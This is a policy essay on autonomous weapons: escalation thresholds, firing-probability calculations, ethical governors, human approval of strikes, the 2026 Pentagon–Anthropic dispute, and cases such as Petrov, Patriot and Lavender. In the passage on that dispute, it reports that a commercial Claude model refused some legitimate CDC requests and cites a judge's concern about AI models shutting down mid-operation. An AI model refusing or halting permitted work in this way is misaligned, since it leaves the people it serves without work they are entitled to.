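Most governments decided that the 1996 restrictions on anti-personnel mines were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed on a complete ban. Their reasons were humanitarian, but a complete ban is also easier for enemies to settle on when they can barely communicate. Thomas Schelling described this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he considered why the main armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Partial rules were possible, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, but each side would have had to guess which one the other would follow. "No gas" was the rule that both could expect the other to guess. In the Korean War, the Yalu River on the Chinese border similarly gave American bombers an obvious place to stop.

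Conspicuous lines also hold better because there is no obvious stopping place just beyond them. An army that has used no gas would have to justify using any at all, but once it has used a little, it can argue that slightly more makes no difference.

A rival's captains can learn a crude limit, such as "it never fires on a vessel with a crew", by watching the drone. They do not know the numbers in a graded limit such as "fire only on boats under 30 tonnes that are within 1,800 metres and closing at more than 25 knots", and see only that the drone fired on one boat and ignored another. Graded limits are tempting again because a drone can apply them reliably, which a frightened gunner could not.

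Crude lines fit some cases badly. A crew could approach in a boat full of explosives, knowing the drone will not shoot. A navy that adopts the line needs another defence against that boat, such as a human gunner.

### How sure a machine must be

If a system may fire by itself, its designers have to decide how high the probability that a target is hostile must be before it fires. Suppose that one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of hostile contacts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 contacts, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are correct.

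Whether 9 per cent is enough depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, C1 the cost of a wrongful attack and C2 the cost of a missed one. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Firing costs less when

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2, or *p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2).

The firing threshold, *p*\*, is therefore C1 ÷ (C1 + C2). If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed one, *p*\* is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time is far below that threshold. To reach 0.9 with a single detector, the navy would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 9,000.

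If a second detector of the same quality also raises the alarm, and the two detectors' errors are independent, the probability that the contact is hostile rises to about 91 per cent, just over the threshold. But a mast that looks like a missile tube to one camera will probably look like one to another. If the second detector repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, instead of one in 100, the probability is only about 50 per cent.

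The result also depends heavily on how many contacts are hostile. A single alarm is right half the time if one contact in 100 is hostile, and about 92 per cent of the time if one in ten is. So it makes sense to have different rules for peace and war. But officers who wrongly believe that a war has begun will overestimate the share of hostile contacts, and their system will fire on ships it would otherwise have left alone. The crew of the *Vincennes* had been fighting Iranian gunboats that morning, which probably made an attack from the air seem more likely.

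The risk of escalation raises C1, because a wrongful attack can kill people far from the target. Suppose failing to attack a real threat would lead to the deaths of ten sailors, while a wrongful attack would sink a coastguard ship and kill the 90 people aboard. Counting only those deaths, *p*\* is 0.9. Now add a 1 per cent chance that the sinking starts a war that kills 20,000. That adds 200 expected deaths, so C1 rises to 290 and *p*\* to 290 ÷ 300, or about 0.967. With a 5 per cent chance of war, C1 is 1,090 and *p*\* is about 0.991.

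The formula leaves out the harm done by a correct attack. Sinking a ship that really is hostile may also start a war. If C3 is that harm, the threshold becomes C1 ÷ (C1 + C2 − C3), and once C3 reaches C2, no level of certainty justifies firing. In the same example, C3 reaches C2 when the attack adds just 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a war, since 0.0005 × 20,000 is 10. Where sinking a hostile ship is more likely to cause a war than letting it attack, better sensors cannot make automatic fire acceptable, so the threshold has to depend on the kind of act rather than the machine's confidence.

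A drone guarding only itself is a simpler case. Nobody is aboard, so a missed attack costs money but no lives. C2 is therefore tiny compared with C1, and *p*\* is close to 1. The drone should almost never fire on a crewed vessel to save itself.

### Turning orders into code

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. They commonly allow force in response to a hostile act or a clear sign of hostile intent. Software can detect many hostile acts, such as a missile launch, but it cannot detect intent, so programmers substitute things it can measure, such as speed and heading. A fast-moving smuggler may then match criteria meant to identify an attacker. When a rule depends on something software cannot measure, it is safer for the system to stop and ask a person.

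Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known design for turning such rules into constraints on a machine. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out, and it works in steps:

1. The targeting software proposes an attack, and the governor intercepts the command.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission orders into statements it can test, such as "the target is a tank" or "a hospital stands 80 metres away".
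3. It tests the attack against every prohibition that programmers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It looks for an order that positively requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none.
5. It compares the available weapons and firing positions and picks the one likely to harm the fewest civilians while still achieving the aim. If the harm would still be out of proportion to the target's military value, it blocks the attack.
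6. Only then does it let the weapon fire.

The weapon therefore holds fire unless the attack passes every test. In simulations that Arkin and two colleagues published in 2009, the governor stopped a drone from firing on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. They based the scenario on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan in which US forces watched a large Taliban gathering at a cemetery and did not strike.

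The original governor has no test for escalation, so it could approve an attack on an unstaffed radar that serves a rival's nuclear forces. Designers could add escalation thresholds to step three as further prohibitions, such as "no attack beyond the median line without a code from the fleet commander". This would be straightforward because the software only has to check a position and a code. Adding the risk of war to the weighing in step five would be much harder because nobody can estimate that risk accurately enough. The whole design also depends on step two, because if the software misidentifies a mast as a missile tube there, the governor will approve the wrong attack even if every later step works as intended.

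An automatic pause is a simpler safeguard. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems that can suspend an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. Designers could add triggers to limit escalation, such as pausing when two sensors disagree or when a second attack comes within a minute of the first. If each side responds to the last attack with 1.2 times its intensity, a pause after three responses leaves the fighting at about 1.7 times its starting intensity, compared with about 38 times after twenty.

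The pause should stop a system from striking back, but not from shooting down incoming missiles, because a ship that stopped defending itself for five minutes might not survive. An enemy crew that knew what triggers a pause might also be able to cause one by painting a humanitarian symbol on a missile boat, although doing so would be a war crime.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would vary autonomy by function. Software that sorts intelligence could have more freedom, while choosing and attacking targets would need immediate human approval. They also want cutoffs that can end a mission, and warnings early enough for a person to act before harm occurs. They accept that human approval causes some delay but think the better judgement is worth it. That trade-off is easier to defend for striking a ship than for intercepting an incoming missile,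 which may leave no time for approval.

### A patrol drone in a disputed strait

Suppose two states claim the same strait, and one of them uses an armed drone to protect its crewed patrol boats. The drone carries four small interceptors and two light missiles, so it cannot fire more than six times whatever its software does. It patrols a box 20 kilometres by 10 for up to four hours. Its rules might look like this:

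| Event | Peace | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival vessel with people aboard comes within 2 km | Film, report and move away | Film, report and move away | Fleet commander may approve an attack |
| A missile or uncrewed craft is about to hit a friendly crewed boat | Intercept without asking | Intercept without asking | Intercept without asking |
| Someone attacks the drone itself | Evade and leave | Evade and leave | May shoot down uncrewed attackers |
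| The drone loses its radio link | Lock weapons and fly home | Lock weapons and fly home | Lock weapons and fly home |
| A target lies beyond the median line | Head of government decides | Head of government decides | Fleet commander decides |
| A target may serve nuclear forces | Head of government decides | Head of government decides | Head of government decides |

Only the defence minister can change the setting from peace to crisis or war, and it returns to peace after 72 hours unless the minister renews it. If the minister forgets, the patrol boats are still protected, because interception is the same in every column. A rival could exploit the rule on radio links by using a jammer to send the drone home. But in a disputed strait, a drone that is allowed to do more on its own when it loses contact is most likely to act alone when its owner knows least about what is happening.

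One weakness of the table is that a rival can probe just below each threshold. If the drone moves away whenever a crewed vessel comes within two kilometres, a dozen fishing boats could drive it out of the strait without firing a shot. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compares this tactic to that of a child who has to stay out of the water but dips a foot in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. The drone could count the approaches and alert the fleet commander after the fifth in a day, since a person can recognise the pattern and respond with a protest or a bigger patrol. Letting the drone fire sooner would be a poor answer, because each step is too small to justify force.

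The rule on nuclear forces depends on knowledge that the drone's owner may not have. Some systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, such as China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either kind of warhead. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir that helps Russia detect nuclear missiles, and American officials told the *Washington Post* that they were concerned. People planned that attack, but software could make a similar one after correctly identifying a radar without recognising its nuclear role. The table therefore covers any target that *may* serve nuclear forces. This is safer, but in a war it could put many of the rival's radars, launchers and command posts off limits until the head of government has time to consider them.

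Each side also has thresholds that the other cannot see. The rival does not know how close its drones can fly to a patrol boat before the patrol drone shoots them down, and the patrol drone's owner does not know whether the rival would regard the loss of a drone as an annoyance or an attack. The two governments may also disagree about which column applies. If one has switched to the crisis or war rules while the other believes it is at peace, the second may send out a routine patrol and meet a response it had no reason to expect.

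### Publishing thresholds or keeping them secret

Publishing a threshold makes a rival less likely to cross it by accident. In May 2020 the US Navy warned mariners in the Gulf region that its ships might treat armed vessels coming within 100 metres as a threat. The Navy gave captains a distance they could measure, but it did not publish its rules of engagement or promise to fire.

Published lines can also mislead. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands, and a British submarine then sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside it, killing 323 people. Britain had warned Argentina that it might attack threatening ships anywhere, but many people had taken the zone to mean that ships outside it were safe.

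The strongest argument for secrecy is that a rival who knows a limit can exploit it. This matters a lot for details such as sensor settings, confidence levels and the number of interceptors left, but less for simple categories. A rival that learns "our drones never fire on crewed vessels in peacetime" may send in more crewed vessels, but it also has less reason to fear the drones or to shoot first. Because a conspicuous limit loses most of its advantage if the rival has never heard of it, it is sensible to publish such limits and keep the numbers behind them secret.

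### Who may set them

Commanders know the waters, the weapons and the enemy, so they are best placed to set distances and times. But they also want freedom to act, and a captain has no authority to accept a risk of war for the whole country. Elected politicians ought to set any line whose crossing could start a war. Annett and Giordano's scheme gives them no explicit role. In it, designers write the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field can override the system.

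Legislatures have that authority but act slowly and cannot foresee what every patrol will encounter. This matters less for simple thresholds, which rarely need to change. A parliament could forbid automatic attacks on another state's crewed vessels in peacetime and let the navy decide how far its drones should stay from them.

Suppliers have a different claim to a say in the thresholds, because they often know best how their systems fail. The Belfer Center points out that national security increasingly depends on the ethical standards and business decisions of private technology companies. It adds that Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models and later dropped the bans.

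A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic tested how far a supplier can limit military use of its system. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is an AI system trained on text to produce text, including recommendations and plans. US defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause for all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions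 but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

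The courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. After the ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it (*The D.C.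 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither sets a limit on autonomous weapons.

The government's main argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in the words of acting attorney general Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical objection that armed forces cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

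Katsas's concern doesn't fit Anthropic's two restrictions well. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so the restrictions could not have shut anything down during an operation. The concern applies better to refusals a company trains into a model. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

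A supplier therefore faces a dilemma over how to limit a system's use. A contract alone cannot stop an attack, and the customer can switch to a company that imposes fewer restrictions. Building a limit into the model could stop an attack, but the limit might also fail during a battle, and it would give a private company power over a decision that belongs to the public. Suppliers can more easily justify telling customers what their tests show a system cannot safely do, and declining to sell it for those uses. Aircraft makers already state the speeds and loads their planes can bear, and leave air forces to decide where to fly them.

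The Pentagon's preferred clause, "all lawful uses," is only as strict as the law, and the laws of war leave most questions about escalation open, so the clause does not supply the missing threshold either. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons, but it can rewrite it on its own. If elected politicians want a limit that neither a company nor a department can change alone, they will have to pass a law.

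## Making human authorisation effective

A law that requires a human to authorise attacks achieves little if that person approves whatever the software proposes. Suppose software recommends sinking a boat and an officer presses a button to agree. The approval protects people only if the officer would probably have refused a wrong recommendation. The officer therefore needs information that could reveal the mistake, time to examine it, freedom to refuse without risking their career, and a control that stops the attack.

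When an act could widen a conflict, someone with the authority to call it off has to consider how the rival will understand it. An ordinary target check does not cover this.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted people to control every individual attack. To do so, they had to have enough information about the target and its surroundings, take a positive step to start the attack, and answer for it afterwards.

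Diplomats and researchers quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control" but never agreed on what would satisfy it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were already criticising its use for this reason in 2015, according to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that military practice has been settling the question in the meantime, because states have come to accept a reduced human role through decades of using air-defence systems. Some 89 states operate these systems, and their operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. If Bode is right, a treaty that demands "meaningful" control without defining it may endorse what armed forces already do.

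In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly by setting two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to its users' reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For instance, a patrol drone that meets this condition stops attacking if a government announces a ceasefire or the crew of a hostile boat surrenders. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

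Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to approve each strike. A drone could meet both on a mission that nobody supervises, which is close to Wood's view that an officer can control a weapon by setting its limits before launch. An officer who approves every strike without understanding the software does not meet the tracing condition, though someone else in the chain might. Tracking is especially hard for escalation. Most governments want to avoid a wider war, but a drone can respond to that reason only if it can identify what would provoke the rival.

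Engineers have tried to measure these conditions, mainly for self-driving cars. Calvert describes a 2024 method that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exercise meaningful control over it. For weapons, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini have proposed if-then rules, which have the same form as escalation thresholds. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part is what a person must do.

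Scoring makes designers consider each person in turn, but the scores depend on judgement, and averaging them can hide a critical weakness. If an officer scores 0.9 for knowledge, 0.9 for authority and 0.1 for time, the average is 0.63, even though the officer has too little time to use the knowledge or the authority. The lowest score is a better guide. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the person stops, is a more direct measure.

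### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy.

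Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts people need different kinds of supervision. But a standard of "appropriate" judgement is very hard to fail. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive's more specific rules are stricter. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

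Some autonomous weapons also need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development of such a weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside what the officials approved.

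The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover weapons whose targets an operator selects, supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against objects such as missiles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, which would include software that only nominates targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would close a large gap, because the software that draws up a target list may influence an attack more than the missile does.

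The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress now requires notice within 30 days of any waiver, including the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019, seven years after the directive first took effect, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

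The rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that, so the 2023 text may since have been replaced. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the review procedure into law. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what human judgement would look like. An inspector could therefore confirm that operators are able to stop a system without finding out whether they would have time to do so.

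### What Britain requires

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The ministry also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Neither statement requires a person to select each target. A British government could therefore hand target selection to software, keep a person somewhere in the process, and maintain that its policy had not changed.

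British programmes heavily emphasise speed. The Digital Targeting Web is a plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. It is meant to let Britain act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. The government has promised a first version in 2026 and a working web in 2027. The army has separately hired 26 companies to develop software for the "Decide" part of targeting. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability".

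Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that small army teams could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour with such a system, or one every 3.6 seconds. Many of these decisions may be trivial, such as moving a sensor, and faster software could in principle leave people more time for the hard ones. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends delegating authority differently to speed up targeting while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. Whether militaries can do both depends largely on how many serious decisions each person receives.

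### Petrov, Patriot and Lavender

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

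Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the false warning if he had passed it on. But his decision shows what a useful check needs. He understood how the system could fail, had a second source of information, and had a few minutes to think. Another officer with the same advantages might still have trusted the computer, and one who dismissed every alarm would have been useless in a real attack. Petrov got little encouragement to use his judgement, since his superiors reprimanded him for leaving gaps in the log.

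On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

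Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None*. The system reported a missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so this order let it fire. In both shootings, someone gave an order or pressed a control just before the launch without knowing what the Patriot would hit.

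Bode argues that automation has made operators' role smaller but harder. They spend long periods with little to do, then have to understand a complicated situation and act within seconds. Practice alone will not solve this, because operators have lost the continuous involvement that would let them understand a sudden alarm.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Israel's use of Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a sample had shown it to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man, and one described himself as merely a "stamp of approval".

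Israel denies the allegations (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). Its army said that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but almost no other errors. A man whom Lavender had confused with a militant would have passed. Unlike the Patriot crews, these officers did not face a missile that would arrive within a minute. The pressure on them came from the number of names and from commanders who wanted more targets.

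A more recent case, the US strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 Iran war, shows that a person can also fail by checking the wrong information. Cole and Wilkinson report allegations that the data were out of date, that an algorithm had identified the target, and that human reviewers missed the error. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated data that produced it will not find the error. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that more than a thousand potential targets had needed reassessment and approval, and that work which once took weeks or months had been done in days, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

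### Experiments on automation bias

In 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a controlled experiment on how readily people defer to a machine, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and a more confident description of the adviser also affected people's answers.

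This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators worse, by removing their suspicion before they understand how the system fails. But the study compared people who already had different levels of knowledge; it did not train anyone. Most participants were also civilians, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions to kill in two experiments published in 2024, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one of them as an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their initial answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but accuracy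 fell to about half after the robot's random feedback.

The task was extremely hard and participants had no second source to consult, so taking advice was not foolish, but they gave too much weight to an adviser with no demonstrated skill. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand to make the decision feel serious, so feeling that a decision is serious does not seem to be enough to prevent deference.

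The timing of advice also matters. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. An officer should therefore record a first view before seeing the software's recommendation, at least when time allows.

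Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed patients from written cases with help from a large language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in some cases. Those given the flawed advice scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those given sound advice. Medicine differs from war, but the result makes it harder to dismiss automation bias as a problem of untrained volunteers.

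### How many checks a team can make

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, roughly the error rate that Lavender's users reported. If reviewers catch 20 per cent of the errors, they stop 20 wrong attacks and approve the other 80. Even if they never reject a correct target, 80 of the 980 approved targets are wrong, so the review lowers the error rate only from 10 per cent to about 8.2 per cent.

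At four minutes per nomination, the team needs nearly 67 hours to review all 1,000, or more than three hours for every error it catches. If each reviewer can check carefully for six hours a day, the number of reviewers needed for 1,000 nominations a day depends on how long each check takes.

| Time per check | Total work per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 1 minute | 16.7 hours | 3 |
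| 4 minutes | 66.7 hours | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 42 |

A commander who orders three reviewers to approve 1,000 targets a day is in effect ordering one-minute checks, whatever the manual requires. If the reviewers insist on four minutes per check, they can review only 270 targets a day, leaving 730 unreviewed. After a week, the backlog exceeds 5,000, and many of the people and vehicles on the list will have moved. It is safer to limit nominations to the number the reviewers can handle. At the rate of 1,000 decisions an hour claimed for small army teams, four-minute checks would require 67 people reviewing at once.

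Better software reduces the number of errors but may make reviewers worse at finding them, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Suppose better software cuts the wrong nominations in every 1,000 from 100 to 20, while the share that reviewers catch falls from 20 per cent to 10. Wrong approvals fall from 80 to 18, so the better software is still worth having. But reviewers now stop only two errors in 1,000 checks, and they will find it hard to believe that the work matters.

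Even a small chance of escalation adds up over so many approvals. If one wrong approval in 1,000 leads to a serious clash with another state, and reviewers let 80 errors through each day, the chance of at least one clash within ten days is about 55 per cent. Catching 60 per cent of errors would lower it to about 33 per cent.

It makes sense for reviewers to spend the most time on nominations where an error could widen the war. If 30 of the 1,000 nominations lie near a border or a site that may serve nuclear forces, reviewing each of those for 40 minutes takes 20 hours, less than a third of the time needed to review all 1,000 for four minutes each. The choice of which nominations get longer reviews should depend on simple facts such as distance from a border, because software that has misidentified a target may also misjudge how sensitive it is.

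### Designing the approval

Designers have to choose between approval, where nothing happens until a person agrees, and a veto, where the weapon attacks unless a person objects. If an operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond in one case out of 20, a system with a veto will attack unchecked in those cases, while one that needs approval will hold fire. The French Crotale air-defence system, as Bode describes it, gives the operator limited time to override its choice. A veto is reasonable when the system is intercepting a missile, since holding fire could kill the crew. An attack on a ship, a base or another state's territory should require approval.

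**Rank.** A senior approver has more authority and a wider view of the conflict but usually less time and less knowledge of the target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned air strike that was likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. The approval rate alone is not enough to judge whether the rule was effective. Commanders may have proposed only strong cases because they knew that he would see them, in which case the rule deterred weak proposals. Or he may have been unable to find fault with cases that his staff had prepared.

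It is usually better to divide the decision to attack. An analyst who knows the sensors can confirm what the target is, while a fleet commander or minister decides whether attacking it is worth the risk of a wider conflict. Either of them alone should be able to stop the attack. Otherwise, each may rely on the other to catch any mistake.

If two reviewers each independently catch 20 per cent of errors, 64 of 100 wrong nominations survive, compared with 80 after one review. But reviewers who look at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes. If the second catches only 5 per cent of what the first missed, 76 survive despite twice the work. The second reviewer should therefore use different sources and should not see the first one's answer. Nuclear forces have long required two officers to act together before a launch. That rule guards well against one officer acting without orders, but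 much less well against a false warning that both believe.

**Information.** The screen should show when each piece of information was collected, where it came from, and the best reason to think the recommendation is wrong. For the boat in the disputed strait, it might show that the object resembling a missile tube could be a mast, that the image is 40 seconds old, and that a coastguard vessel of similar size left port that morning. The screen should also show the median line and any known link to nuclear forces. More data does not always help, because an officer with one minute to read 30 documents will probably read only the software's summary.

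**Time.** *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive it, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. A minimum would prevent an interface from collecting approvals as fast as someone can click. But five seconds is a quarter of the time that Lavender's users reportedly spent on each target, and it is too short to open a second source. Armed forces might also treat the legal minimum as proof of an adequate review. The minimum should depend on how long trained people need to find planted errors, which is likely to be at least minutes for an act that could start a war. If no one decides in the time available, the request should lapse.

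At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speed has military value, because a mobile launcher may leave before a long review ends. A delay for review is easiest to justify when the target will stay in place, as most buildings will.

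**Lost communications.** Designers can program a drone that loses contact to go home, attack only targets that a person has already approved, or choose new ones. The original 2012 version of the Pentagon directive barred uncrewed systems from choosing new targets after losing contact if an operator normally selects their targets. Attacking approved targets is often reasonable in open war, but the approval should expire, perhaps after ten minutes for a ship at sea, because a ceasefire may begin or a civilian vessel may arrive in the meantime. If drones go home when they lose contact, jamming can force them to leave, so a navy also needs crewed ships or spare links.

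The person who must approve a strike may be unreachable. If only the head of government can authorise a strike beyond the median line, the drone should not gain that power because a phone connection fails. The government can name deputies in advance, in order of succession, and give them the same information as the head of government.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

Armed forces could look for several warning signs in their own records, which would also help them find what Renic calls suffocation points:

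- Reviewers approve almost everything, including nominations that later prove wrong.
- They spend no longer on difficult cases than on easy ones, or approve targets without opening the evidence.
- The number of nominations rises but the number of reviewers does not.
- A refusal requires a written explanation and an approval does not.
- Commanders set quotas, or reviewers who refuse often lose their posts.
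- Reviewers cannot explain afterwards why they approved a particular target, except by repeating the software's score.

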